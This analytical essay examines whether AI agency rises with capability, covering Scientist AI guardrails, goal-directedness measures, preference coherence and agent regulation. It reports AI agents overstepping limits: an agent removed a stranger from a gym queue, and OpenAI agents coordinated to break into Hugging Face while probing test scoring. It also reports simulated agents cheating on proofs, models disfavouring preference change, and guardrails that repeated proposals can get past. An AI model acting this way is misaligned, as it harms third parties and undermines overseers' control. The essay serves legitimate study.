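The 2026 paper handles self-fulfilling forecasts differently from the 2025 proposal. The predictor now learns to forecast what would happen if the system published a particular answer, and a published probability q should satisfy

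$$q = Q\big(y \mid x,\ \text{publish } q\big)$$

In the bank example, both 10 and 99 per cent satisfy this condition. The scaffold chooses between them by rules that people can inspect, such as preferring the answer with the lower risk of harm. When no answer satisfies the condition, the scaffold publishes the figure that comes closest. For example, if drivers avoid a road whenever the forecast chance of a traffic jam is above 50 per cent, the real chance may be 20 per cent after a high forecast and 80 per cent after a low one. The scaffold's choices affect the world, but they follow readable code, and training never rewards the predictor for the results.

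A network may also contain knowledge that its outputs do not reveal. AI safety researchers call the task of extracting it "eliciting latent knowledge". Bengio and colleagues think the Explainer helps because it has to give its reasons in ordinary language, and the predictor assigns each reason a probability. In a dishonest explanation, all those probabilities would have to be consistent with one another and still lead to a false conclusion, and training penalises inconsistency.

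Bengio's *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* does not claim to solve the problem of getting a network to report everything it has learned. A network might recognise a pattern in microscope images that no language has a word for, and the Explainer could not mention it. The paper argues that this is acceptable because the system may withhold knowledge but will not lie, so people can trust it when it expresses high confidence. For a guardrail, though, withholding can be as bad as lying, because the estimate of harm may be too low if the system has detected a hazard it cannot put into words.

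### Experiments and tools

In an appendix to their 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues consider an objection similar to Gwern's, that competitive AI must run experiments, ask questions and use tools. They answer that a system can do all of this without an agentic predictor, because a scaffold or a person can take the actions.

Suppose two theories about a catalyst are equally likely. The predictor estimates that one experiment would give a positive result 90 per cent of the time under the first theory and 10 per cent under the second. For another experiment, the figures are 60 and 50 per cent. A positive result would raise the probability of the first theory to 90 per cent in the first experiment but only to about 55 per cent in the second. Ordinary software can make this comparison and recommend the first experiment. A chemist runs it, and the result becomes part of the next question to the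 predictor.

The same rules apply when the system uses tools. It may search a database if this makes its answer to the current question more accurate, but it must contextualise any documents it finds before the predictor uses them. If a trained component chooses which searches to run, developers should measure its success by how much it reduces the predictor's error, not by its effects on the world. Such a component is an agent only in the weak sense that Gwern's examples are, such as the program that keeps halving the range of doses.

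This answers part of Gwern's argument about learning. The whole system can still choose its own data, but Bengio and colleagues do not show that it would learn as quickly as a network trained with rewards for results. They warn that training the predictor on feedback from its own interactions would bring back the pressure they want to remove. If a developer's predictor were falling behind rivals that trained theirs this way, the developer would have a strong incentive to do the same. Bengio and colleagues also expect the predictor to retain all the abilities of a language model with similar data and computing power, but this is a requirement for a future design that they have not tested.

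### The predictor inside an agent

The guarantees cover only the predictor, and people can still make it part of an agent. Lu and Bengio describe a scaffold that proposes to install a software patch. The predictor estimates how likely the patch is to fix the fault, interrupt an essential service or create a new weakness, and fixed rules then determine whether the patch is installed. The agent's goals are easy to inspect if people wrote the scaffold as ordinary code. In the 2026 paper, a scaffold may also consult an untrusted agentic model, whose goals may be as hard to inspect as those of any current system.

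An agent can also exploit mistakes that would otherwise be harmless. Suppose the guardrail wrongly approves one harmful plan in 1,000, and its mistakes are independent. An agent that keeps proposing different harmful plans then has about a 63 per cent chance of getting one approved within 1,000 attempts. The theorem does not cover uncoordinated mistakes or questions designed to fool the predictor. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) argues on theoretical grounds that external filters cannot reliably make an AI system safe, and questions the use of Scientist AI as a guardrail for that reason.

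Someone also has to decide what counts as harm. Lu and Bengio recount a 2026 incident in which an Australian man asked his AI agent whether it could move him up the waiting list for a gym class. The agent found that the booking system did not check who was cancelling a reservation, and it removed the person at the front of the queue. A guardrail that blocked only catastrophes would have allowed this, but one that blocked any action that left another person worse off would stop the agent from booking the last place in a class. Bengio and colleagues admit that a definition of harm robust to determined attempts to get around it would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. They think an imperfect definition is good enough for their purposes because it affects only the guardrail and the safety analysis, not the predictor's training.

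An independent blog post, *Some Thoughts on Bengio’s Scientist AI*, argues that a successful Scientist AI would run into the same alignment failures as agents. This argument is most plausible when someone has put the predictor inside an agent. The author also doubts that LawZero's method would work, and considers it philosophically difficult to build an AI that predicts the world without modelling itself. The 2026 design avoids some of that difficulty because it requires the predictor to forecast the effects of its own answers.

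### Progress towards a working system

As of November 2026, none of the papers on LawZero's research page reported a trained Scientist AI. The 2026 paper lists requirements for contextualisation but does not give a complete algorithm. An algorithm would have to sort a vast amount of text, including articles that mix measurements with opinions and quote other people's claims, without mislabelling too many claims as facts. In July, LawZero (2026) announced that Nvidia had donated computing resources, which LawZero described as essential for training and evaluating core components at scale.

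Bengio and colleagues do not want to build the final predictor from an existing language model. Doing so would be cheaper, but such a model has already learned to imitate people, which would defeat part of the purpose. They do think researchers could retrain a language model by their method as an experiment, to see whether it became safer or more accurate.

According to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*, LawZero began with $30 million and planned to demonstrate its method on open-source models. After that, Bengio hoped to persuade donors, governments or AI companies to pay for training at the scale of leading systems. He thinks a guardrail has to be at least as smart as the agent it monitors, so the predictor he needs becomes more expensive as agents become more capable.

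## Whether agency rises with capability in current models

Until someone trains a predictor like Bengio's, evidence about the link between intelligence and agency has to come from existing language models. If current training methods tend to produce both, more capable models should also be more goal-directed. This is hard to check because a more capable model will achieve more of the goals people give it even if it is no more inclined to pursue them.

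### Measuring goal-directedness separately from skill

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, compare what a model achieves with what it could have achieved by making full use of its abilities:

$$GD = \frac{R_{\text{actual}} - R_{\text{random}}}{R_{\text{full}} - R_{\text{random}}}$$

R_actual is the model's average score on a task, R_random is the average score from choosing actions at random, and R_full is the score the model would get if it used all its relevant abilities. A result of 1 means the model uses all of those abilities, and 0 means it does no better than chance.

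Suppose random moves in a puzzle earn 10 points. One model scores 14 and could have scored 18, so its goal-directedness is 4/8, or 0.5. A stronger model scores 18 and could have scored 24, which gives 8/14, or about 0.57. The stronger model beats random play by twice as much but is only slightly more goal-directed. If it had scored 16, it would still have beaten the first model but would have been less goal-directed, at about 0.43.

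Estimating R_full is the difficult part. Everitt and colleagues chose tasks that divide into parts, tested each model on the parts separately, and simulated how well it would do on the whole task if it did each part as well as it had in isolation. In one task, the model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks, each between 5 and 10 centimetres tall. It can measure the blocks any number of times, but each measurement is typically off by about 10 per cent. A single measurement of an 8-centimetre block is off by about 0.8 centimetres, whereas the average of 16 measurements is off by about 0.2. If a model measures a block many times when asked for its height but only once when building a tower, it is not using an ability it has.

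In the other tasks, models had to divide blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, build such towers while some of their actions went wrong and irrelevant Wikipedia passages appeared, or do all of this without knowing the blocks' heights in advance. Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. The oldest was GPT-3.5 Turbo.

Most of the models did not fully use their abilities, even though no task involved more than five blocks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each, wrote that it should probably measure them again, and then started building without doing so. GPT-4o was almost perfect at building towers to a given specification, but when it also had to choose the towers, it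 did no better than models that were worse at building.

The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, and in a similar order on a separate test of whether a model would rebuild a fallen tower. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results on the tallest-tower task, but they remained well below the model's estimated ceiling. Everitt and colleagues conclude that goal-directedness is a fairly stable property of a model and is distinct from how well the model performs.

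This is good evidence that a more capable model is not automatically goal-directed to the same degree. It is weaker evidence about whether goal-directedness rises with capability, since the two models with the highest scores were also among the newest, and eight models are too few to separate the effect of capability from that of each company's training. The formula also measures only how well a model pursues the goal in the prompt. Developers may train models to keep their answers short, so a model that stops measuring early could be pursuing brevity instead.

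The study's biggest limitation is the age and type of its models. Everitt and colleagues also tried reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, but had to exclude them because they often invented the environment's replies instead of waiting for them. Most leading systems now reason this way, and the models in the study are far less capable than those of late 2026.

### Telling a missing goal from a wrong map

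Even with a good estimate of a model's abilities, its failures can be misleading, because a model may pursue a goal and fail only because its information is wrong, like a driver who follows an outdated map to the airport and ends up in the wrong place. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) looked for mistakes of this kind inside GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI reasoning model that anyone can download and inspect.

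The model moved through mazes one square at a time and could see the whole maze. Its moves got worse as the mazes got larger and had more walls, but rotating or reflecting a maze made no significant difference. When it needed a key to open a door on the way, it fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. Arghal and colleagues then removed the door, which made the key useless. The model still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association sometimes competed with its instructions.

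Arghal and colleagues also trained a small separate network to reconstruct the maze from the model's internal activity. The reconstructions were blurry but placed the goal close to its true position. On average, about 58 per cent of the moves that were wrong in the real maze would have been right in the reconstructed one. Many of the model's apparent lapses may therefore have come from errors in its internal picture of the maze.

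That interpretation depends on the model using the map that the second network found. Arghal and colleagues tested this by altering the model's internal activity, but its moves changed only when they altered every layer at once. They consider a causal link between the map and the moves unproven. Because they studied only one model, their results cannot show whether goal-directedness rises with capability, though the same method could be applied to a series of models.

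### One general ability or several

Researchers can also compare many models to see whether skill at acting rises with their other abilities. Krakauer (2026) points out in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that "general intelligence" in psychology refers to correlations between abilities, not the number of abilities someone has. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others.

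Language models show the same pattern. *Benchmark correlations*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, compares how 17 standard tests rank models. It found a median correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean that two tests ranked the models in exactly the same order. The median was 0.79 for tests in the same category and 0.68 for tests in different categories, so the kind of test makes little difference.

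Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies principal component analysis to models' test scores. This method finds the weighted sum of scores that accounts for as much of the variation between models as possible, then the one that accounts for as much as possible of what is left, and so on. The first component captured about half the variation. It looks like general capability, because it gave similar positive weights to tests of scientific knowledge, competition mathematics and software repair.

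The second component was much smaller and only borderline significant. It gave high positive weights to tests in which a model operates a computer, works in a simulated company or builds a factory in a video game, and negative weights to tests of video understanding and very hard mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, while GPT-5 was among the five lowest. Epoch AI suggests that Anthropic deliberately focused on agentic work.

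The analysis considers two explanations for the large general component. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on nearly everything, so a developer who improves it will improve agentic skill too. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and developers pay to improve each one because customers want them all. A developer could save money by leaving out agentic skill only in the contingent world. Epoch AI treats the second component as slight evidence for the contingent world.

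I put little weight on a borderline result, especially because Epoch AI estimated many missing scores from the scores of similar models. The number of components also varies between studies. According to the *ADELE technical blog*, one earlier analysis of language models found three underlying factors and another found one. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* extends Epoch AI's single scale to four skills.

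The large general component is much better established, and it suggests that models that know more are usually better at multi-step jobs. But these tests measure whether a model can do a job someone has given it, so a model could get the top score on all of them without having any goal that lasts beyond the job.

### Whether larger models have more consistent preferences

Goals that outlast a job might first appear as stable preferences about the world. Coherence arguments suggest that more capable systems will have more consistent preferences, and Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested this on 23 language models in *Utility Engineering*. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. They then repeatedly asked each model which of two outcomes it preferred, presenting the options in both orders.

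They then looked for a set of utilities that would reproduce each model's choices. In their statistical model, every outcome has an average utility μ and a variance σ², and the probability of choosing x over y is

$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point. If the parrot has an average utility of 1, a bicycle has an average utility of 0, and both have a variance of 0.5, the model should choose the parrot about 84 per cent of the time. The more accurately such numbers predict a model's choices, the more coherent its preferences are.

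Larger and more capable models had more coherent preferences. Circular preferences, like those of the buyer who kept moving between Oslo, Lisbon and Dublin, appeared in fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples in the largest models, whereas choosing by coin toss would produce them in 25 per cent. Larger models also valued gambles closer to the average value of their possible results. The largest models answered open-ended questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire, with the highest-utility option more than 60 per cent of the time.

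Mazeika and colleagues conclude that language models have developed value systems in a meaningful sense. One worrying result is that larger models were less favourable to having their preferences changed in future, although the researchers stress that this doesn't show models actively resisting change. The results on power were more reassuring. More capable models were more averse to gaining power by coercion, and their moderate liking for other kinds of power did not grow with capability. Models' preferences can evidently become more consistent without the models becoming more power-seeking.

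Other researchers have found that models' expressed preferences change easily. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) reports that models' apparent cultural preferences shifted when the rating scale had five points instead of four, or when the role assigned in the prompt changed trivially. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) found that minor changes in context could substantially alter a model's apparent preferences. Mazeika and colleagues averaged over several ways of framing each question, which should reduce this problem, but a preference that is stable on average may still poorly predict what a model does in a particular situation.

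Consistency may also be limited to simple choices. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked models to estimate a person's preferences in numbers. If a model estimates that someone would pay €30 for a lamp and €20 for a clock, it should also estimate that the person would want €10 to swap the lamp for the clock. The models' answers departed so far from this rule that no single utility function could faithfully summarise them. These judgements were about other people's preferences, so they are only indirect evidence against the claim that models have coherent preferences of their own.

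*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) is a more direct challenge. It tested whether seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2, act on their preferences. It first confirmed that those preferences are coherent. Utilities fitted to some of a model's choices correctly predicted about 94 per cent of its remaining choices.

Each model then wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations for an imaginary competition. The prompt said that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's entry won. The model had ranked this outcome high in one version of the prompt and low in the other. Other language models compared the two entries without knowing which outcome each was written for. If the preferences had worked as incentives, the entries written for preferred outcomes should have been better. They won 51.2 per cent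 of the comparisons, which is indistinguishable from chance.

When urged to make an effort, the models wrote entries that won about 77 per cent of comparisons against entries written without urging, so they could have done better work. Some consequences of winning also affected how well they did. When winning would fund something harmful, of a kind that developers had probably trained the models to avoid, their entries won only about 40 per cent of comparisons against those with no stated consequence.

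Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent preferences are not evidence of motivation. I find this persuasive for the kind of work they tested, and it suggests that the preferences in *Utility Engineering* are more like opinions than goals. But developers may have trained the models to do good work whoever benefits, so the result may show the effect of that training rather than how models would behave without it. Zhou and Ackerman also didn't give the models a long task, tools, or another way to bring about the outcomes they preferred.

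### How models fail on long tasks

A system with a goal of its own should fail in a recognisable way, by repeatedly steering towards the same wrong result. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to measure how often failures look like this. They gave each model the same task at least 30 times and divided its error into two parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

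Bias is how far a model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ from each other. Error-incoherence is the share of total error (squared bias plus variance) that comes from variance. Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always answers 14 has a squared bias of 16 and no variance, so its incoherence is 0. A model that answers 6 half the time and 14 the other half is right on average but has a variance of 16, so its incoherence is 1. Both models have the same total error, but only the first always errs in the same direction.

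Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, software repair and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the more of their error came from variance. Longer reasoning might only reflect harder questions, so they also compared long and short attempts at the same question. Variance still made up more of the error in the long attempts, though these were about equally accurate.

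Larger Qwen3 models were less incoherent on easy questions but, if anything, more incoherent on the hardest ones. In another experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained networks to imitate a simple program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Making the networks larger reduced bias much faster than variance. They interpret this to mean that the networks learn the right goal before they learn to pursue it steadily. They expect future AI failures to resemble industrial accidents more often than the determined pursuit of a wrong goal.

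RobertM criticises the paper sharply in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*. His main objection is that "incoherence" in this sense has little to do with whether a system can pursue a goal, because it is only variance's share of the remaining error. If an early model has a squared bias of 9 and a variance of 1, and a later one has a squared bias of 0.01 and a variance of 0.09, incoherence rises from 10 to 90 per cent, yet the later model makes a hundredth of the error and is far better at reaching its target. He also argues that a small network's bias in the imitation experiment shows a lack of ability, not a different goal.

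One of the researchers replied that "coherence" had been a confusing word for what they measured, which was whether a model's errors are consistent from one attempt to the next. They revised their blog post but defended the paper, saying that the effect of longer tasks was extremely robust and the effect of model size was complex. They said companies are working to reduce all kinds of errors, and the open question is what the remaining errors will look like.

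Even the effect of length may come from the questions rather than the model. *Another short critique of the Anthropic Hot Mess paper* suggests that, for many questions, a long chain of plausible reasoning can justify more of the possible answers than a short one can, so long attempts would vary more whatever model was answering. *The Hot Mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* adds that inconsistent errors can have at least three causes, each needing a different fix.

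These criticisms do not dispute the measurements, but they weaken the conclusion about agency. A model that completes a long task has kept to the goal, and a study of errors does not measure that success. The findings do count against the simple view that larger models automatically pursue some fixed wrong goal more and more consistently, but they count much less against Soares's claim that success at long tasks requires persistence. One participant in the discussion imagined a system that had become better at everything except breaking new problems into familiar ones. It could be more capable than most people at most tasks but hopeless at long projects. The participant thought the distinction hardly mattered because AI companies explicitly want systems that can finish long projects.

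### What reinforcement learning adds

Companies try to build such systems largely through reinforcement learning. Unlike pretraining, which corrects a network after every word fragment, reinforcement learning on a long task may give a reward only at the end. If a model makes fifty changes to a faulty program and the tests then pass, training makes the whole sequence of actions more likely, including reading an error message, abandoning an approach and trying another. This training can therefore reward persistence as well as skill.

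A model's final scores do not show whether its capability or its agency has improved. Suppose a job has 50 steps, and a model makes a mistake in 2 per cent of them. If any uncorrected mistake ruins the job and the model corrects none, it completes the job about 36 per cent of the time. Training might make the model a better programmer and halve its rate of mistakes, or it might leave the rate unchanged but teach the model to notice and repair half of its mistakes before going on. In either case, the model now completes the job about 61 per cent of the time.

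Giving the original model many attempts at a problem would help to show what training changed. If the model solves the problem in one attempt out of ten, it has about an 88 per cent chance of solving it at least once in twenty. Training that raises the success rate to six in ten has mostly made the model more reliable at something it could already do. If the original model fails in thousands of attempts and the trained one succeeds, training has probably added a new ability.

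The evidence so far suggests that reinforcement learning somewhat increases both capability and agency. Hägele and colleagues argue that language models are not optimisers before this training and have to be taught to act like them. They also report that reasoning models, which developers train this way, do better when they have more time to think. Raising the limit on reasoning slightly reduced incoherence in every model tested except Claude Sonnet 4. They think this is probably because the models go back and correct mistakes, which Guo and colleagues saw DeepSeek-R1 learn to do during training. Correcting mistakes this way is a modest form of persistence, and it also makes a model more capable.

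It is less clear how far such habits spread. Epoch AI notes that developers are investing heavily in separate training environments for particular industries. This suggests that practice at a few long tasks doesn't make models good at all of them, though developers might make the same investment even if skills transferred well. If training a model only on software also made it more persistent at legal research, that would be evidence of a general tendency to pursue goals. Otherwise, its persistence would look more like part of its skill with software.

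The most useful experiment would apply Everitt and colleagues' formula to one model before and after reinforcement learning. They left training for goal-directedness to future work, and their difficulties with reasoning models show why the comparison isn't easy. Without that comparison, researchers can say that reinforcement learning makes models better at finishing long tasks, but not how much of the improvement comes from ability and how much from persistence.

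### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, during a test of their hacking skills, OpenAI's agents showed great persistence in doing something nobody had asked them to do. They broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out (*OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, 2026). METR, an organisation that studies the abilities and behaviour of AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorised shared board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

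METR's August report judged that the models seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test's scoring system worked, not to steal the answers. This looks like power-seeking in a limited sense, since information about the scoring could help them do well. It doesn't suggest that they had a long-standing plan against Hugging Face or an ambition unrelated to the test.

The Hugging Face incident is much more troubling than the earlier case in which o1 restarted a broken server. It is harder to describe as persistence within a task, because the agents attacked a real company that had no part in the test. The incident is strong evidence that agents can pursue unrequested intermediate goals, and can do so together. Christiano replied to Soares that people can control what a system "wants" by changing its prompt, but that is little comfort if the system pursues the goal in its prompt by means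 its developers did not foresee.

OpenAI's agents had tools, a task and a score to improve, and OpenAI had trained them to act, so their behavior is not evidence that intelligence alone produced their goals. Someone who believes that agency comes from intelligence would expect them to behave like agents, but so would someone who believes that it comes entirely from training and scaffolding.

Hundreds of agents built in the same way provide little more evidence than one that intelligence leads to agency, because their shared training could explain the behavior of them all. Researchers would need to compare these agents with a similarly intelligent system that had not been trained to pursue goals, and with a weaker system that had the same training as the agents. If the system without goal training began to seek information or access that its task didn't require, the bundling claim would become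 much more plausible. If only the systems trained as agents did so, the training would be the more likely cause.

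## Who can limit the agency of AI systems

Even if developers could build very intelligent systems with little agency, they might not want to. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) hold that capability and agency can be separated in theory, but that pressure favours autonomy in practice. Most of them work at Google DeepMind, and they include Legg and Hutter, whose formula for intelligence measures only success at reaching goals. If they are right, the agency of future systems will depend on who faces that pressure and who can resist it.

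### Why people would build agents anyway

Agents save labour that tools cannot. Suppose an insurer receives 10,000 claims a month, and a clerk spends six minutes checking each payment that a tool recommends, or 1,000 hours in total. If an agent pays the claims itself and passes only the doubtful 5 per cent to the clerk, the checks take only 50 hours. The same model could assess the claims in both cases, so the insurer saves 950 hours purely by letting it act.

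An insurer has less reason to consider harm to other people. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) reports the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson's argument that incentives in the AI industry favour automating people's work over helping them do it. Acemoglu has also shown that market failures can systematically push innovation in directions worse for society. Strong demand for agents would therefore be poor evidence that a society is better off with agents than with tools.

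Speed matters most against an opponent. Genewein and colleagues think that cheaper AI gives both attackers and defenders in computer security a reason to use much more AI. A defender whose software waits twenty minutes for a person to approve each countermeasure is in trouble if the attacker's software needs only two minutes. Each side then has a reason to stop requiring human approval, even if both would prefer a slower contest.

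Companies can get into a similar position without anyone meaning harm. Imagine two software firms that would each earn €10 million a year if both sold tools. If only one of them sold agents, it would win customers from the other and earn €14 million, leaving its rival with €5 million. If both sold agents, they would share the market as before but pay for accidents, and each would earn €8 million. Whatever its rival does, each firm earns more by selling agents, so both end up with €8 million. Neither can get back to €10 million alone, but a law or an agreement that bound both could make that possible.

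Genewein and colleagues describe a comparable theory about states, which one of them, Allan Dafoe, developed in earlier work. Over long periods, states that adopt technologies that make them richer or stronger tend to survive and expand, and those that refuse tend to lose influence, whether or not the technology improves anyone's life.

Turning a predictor into an agent also takes little effort compared with training the predictor. It requires little more than a scaffold, and companies sell many of the components ready-made. OpenAI's developer documentation, which includes its *Changelog*, lists tools, background execution and the use of several agents at once among the standard features.

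Large companies in particular are responding to these incentives. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,719 people by the consultancy McKinsey in May and June. McKinsey defined agents as systems that act in the real world and can plan and carry out several steps of a workflow autonomously. At organisations with annual revenue of at least $1 billion, 40 per cent of respondents said their organisation was scaling agents in at least one business function, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. At smaller organisations, the share stayed at about 22 per cent.

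*The Agentic Economy* (2026) treats adoption figures like McKinsey's as signs of pressure to adopt agents, not as proof that firms have completed the transition. That seems sensible, because a company can expand its use of agents while an employee still approves every important step.

### Why many buyers may still prefer tools

McKinsey's survey also gives some reasons to doubt that agents will replace tools everywhere. Of the respondents, 47 per cent said their organisations were scaling chatbots across the enterprise, compared with about two in ten for agents. One respondent in five said operating costs had limited their organisation's use of AI. Only 37 per cent said AI had contributed at all to their organisation's operating profit, about the same as the year before, even though more organisations were using it widely.

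The profit figure covers AI of every kind, so it doesn't show that agents fail to pay for themselves. The 6 per cent of respondents who reported the largest benefits from AI were more than three times as likely as the others to be scaling agents in most business functions. Agents may have produced those benefits, or well-run companies may adopt new technology sooner.

Liability can change which kind of system is cheaper. In the insurer's case, suppose that each check by the clerk costs €3 and catches every mistake. If the agent makes one bad payment in 1,000, and each costs the insurer €1,000, unchecked mistakes cost an average of €1 per claim. The insurer saves €2 per claim by dropping the checks. If the courts then make it compensate customers in full, so that a mistake costs €10,000, unchecked mistakes cost €10 per claim and the insurer will want to keep the clerk. In general, checking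 is worth the money when

$$c < p \times L$$

where c is the cost of a check, p is the probability of a mistake that the check would catch, and L is what such a mistake costs the company.

Better models reduce p. If the insurer's next model makes one mistake in 10,000, unchecked mistakes again cost €1 per claim, even under the stricter rule, and the clerk's job is back at risk. Poor reliability therefore protects tools only until the models improve. Legislators can respond by raising L, but a company cannot pay out more than it owns, so it still has too little reason to prevent a disaster that would bankrupt it many times over.

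Customers can also push for limits, since few want an agent that exceeds its instructions. That gives developers a commercial reason to make agents obedient, though not to make them less able to act alone. Genewein and colleagues think that a large, visible accident, or a credible near miss, could make further big steps in AI politically or commercially impossible. They also cite research in which people strongly supported regulating AI even when told that regulation might delay its benefits.

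### Where limits can apply

A developer can limit agency earliest, by choosing what training rewards. For example, the developer could withhold reward when a model finishes a task by exceeding its permissions, or reward it for stopping to ask when the instructions are unclear. The developer could also train for accuracy alone, as in the design for a Scientist AI. Customers mostly have to accept the model as trained.

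OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, calls for requiring developers to have structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a leading model. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, a comprehensive, evidence-based argument about risk like those used in other safety-critical industries. OpenAI describes this as a goal, because each new level of AI capability adds complexity that makes it hard to argue as rigorously as in aviation or nuclear power. The documentation would give someone an occasion to ask what a training run was rewarding before it continued, though it would not itself limit agency.

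Whoever deploys a model decides its tools and permissions. A hospital pharmacy could let a model read stock levels and draft orders but let only a pharmacist send them. Permissions are easy to inspect, but they can combine in ways nobody intended. For example, an agent that can read a manager's email and browse the web can request password resets for many of the manager's accounts and open the emailed links.

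The deployer can also limit how long the system runs unattended. An agent that takes an action every ten seconds takes 360 in an hour and 8,640 in a day. If someone reviews its work once a day instead of once an hour, the agent can build 24 times as many actions on an early mistake before anyone notices.

Other AI systems could monitor AI systems more often than people can. Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment in which AI agents had to prove increasingly hard mathematical conjectures for a simulated conference. One agent found a bug that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and the trick spread through the group. Several agents then objected to the cheating without being told to, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott. The researchers who ran the experiment believe that these whistleblowers could have contained the cheating if they had been able to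 punish cheaters or reach the experimenters. But an AI monitor that can punish other systems has more agency than one that only reports. Genewein and colleagues also warn that monitors would need protection against collusion and persuasion.

A government can make any of these limits compulsory. Genewein and colleagues list measures already in force or under development, including licences that depend on how much computing power a developer uses, compulsory tests before release and requirements to report incidents. None of these limits agency itself. Computing power, for example, is a rough guide to how capable a model is, and a non-agentic predictor might use as much of it as an agent.

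### Putting a number on agency

To cap agency itself, a law would need some way to measure it. Seán Boddy and Joshua Joseph propose one in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, a short preprint from September 2025 that contains no experiments. They complain that existing tests of AI agents mix up agency with intelligence, and suggest measuring agency along three dimensions:

- Preference rigidity is how consistently a system keeps the same preferences and ways of deciding across different tasks.
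- Independent operation is how far it can get without human oversight, by making reasonable assumptions instead of asking.
- Goal persistence is how steadily it pursues a goal when it meets obstacles, changing its approach where necessary.

Each dimension would have its own "agency slider". The idea builds on research by Yida Chen and colleagues, who trained simple statistical models, called probes, to detect a chatbot's internal picture of its user's age, gender, education and social status. Users could see that picture on a dashboard and adjust it. Boddy and Joseph would train similar probes on tasks with many steps, so that one probe might learn to recognise persistence. While the model was running, software would then adjust its internal activity:

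$$h_\ell \leftarrow h_\ell + \alpha_d \, v_{d,\ell}$$

Here h is the list of numbers that represents the model's activity at layer ℓ, and v is the direction in which those numbers move when dimension d, such as persistence, increases. The number α sets how far to push them along v. If an operator sets persistence to 0 on a scale from −1 to 1 and the probe reads 0.6, the software makes α more and more negative until the reading falls to 0. An α of 1 would always move the reading by one standard deviation, so a given setting would mean the same thing on different models.

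Boddy and Joseph suggest different settings for different jobs. An agent in critical infrastructure might have low preference rigidity and little independence, but high persistence to make it reliable. A research assistant could have more independence. Regulators could require tests of whether a system stays within its limits under hostile conditions, and set stricter limits in sensitive fields. Insurers could charge more for agents that score higher, and Boddy and Joseph point out that insurers once helped get airbags into cars. For risks to society as a whole, they propose an absolute ceiling above which further development or deployment would be illegal.

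The sliders may not work, because a probe can find a pattern that has little effect on what the model does. Arghal and colleagues could not rule this out in their maze experiment. Agency can also come from outside the model. A model with its persistence turned down might give up after two attempts, but a scaffold could restart it 500 times with the same goal. A regulator would have to test the whole system and retest it whenever a customer changed the scaffold.

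A single ceiling on agency would also hide important differences. One agent might score 0.9 for persistence, 0.2 for independence and 0.1 for rigidity, while another scores 0.4 on all three. Both average 0.4, but the first is more worrying if someone assigns it a harmful task, because it hardly ever gives up. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) argues against reducing agency to a single score and proposes separate measures of, for example, whether a system acts at the right time and whether it stays within its mandate.

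Lassiter and Bent describe a test, FIT-Eval, that rates several aspects of a system's intentions by level and uses the levels as thresholds for managing risk. On its scale for purpose, a system at level 0 only reacts, one at level 1 can restate its goal but is easy to redirect, and one at level 4 sustains its own aims across different situations. These levels would let a regulator set a separate limit for each aspect.

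But some of what these tests count as agency is also useful for security. FIT-Eval counts resistance to hostile redirection as evidence of a stable purpose, and a bank would want its agent to ignore instructions that a fraudster hid in an email. A ceiling that made agents easy to redirect would also make them easy to hijack. Regulators would need to distinguish a system that resists strangers from one that resists its owner, and they could not do so from a low stability score.

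### Keeping autonomy, generality and intelligence apart

A government could avoid measuring agency so precisely by ruling out a dangerous combination of properties instead. The physicist Anthony Aguirre proposes something similar in *Keep the Future Human* (2023). He describes AGI as the overlap of high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence, and wants people to build controllable tools outside that overlap. His chapter on tools counts systems that are autonomous but not general among the least problematic. A robot vacuum cleaner would be one example. Aguirre thinks tools could provide almost everything people want from AGI and are probably manageable in principle.

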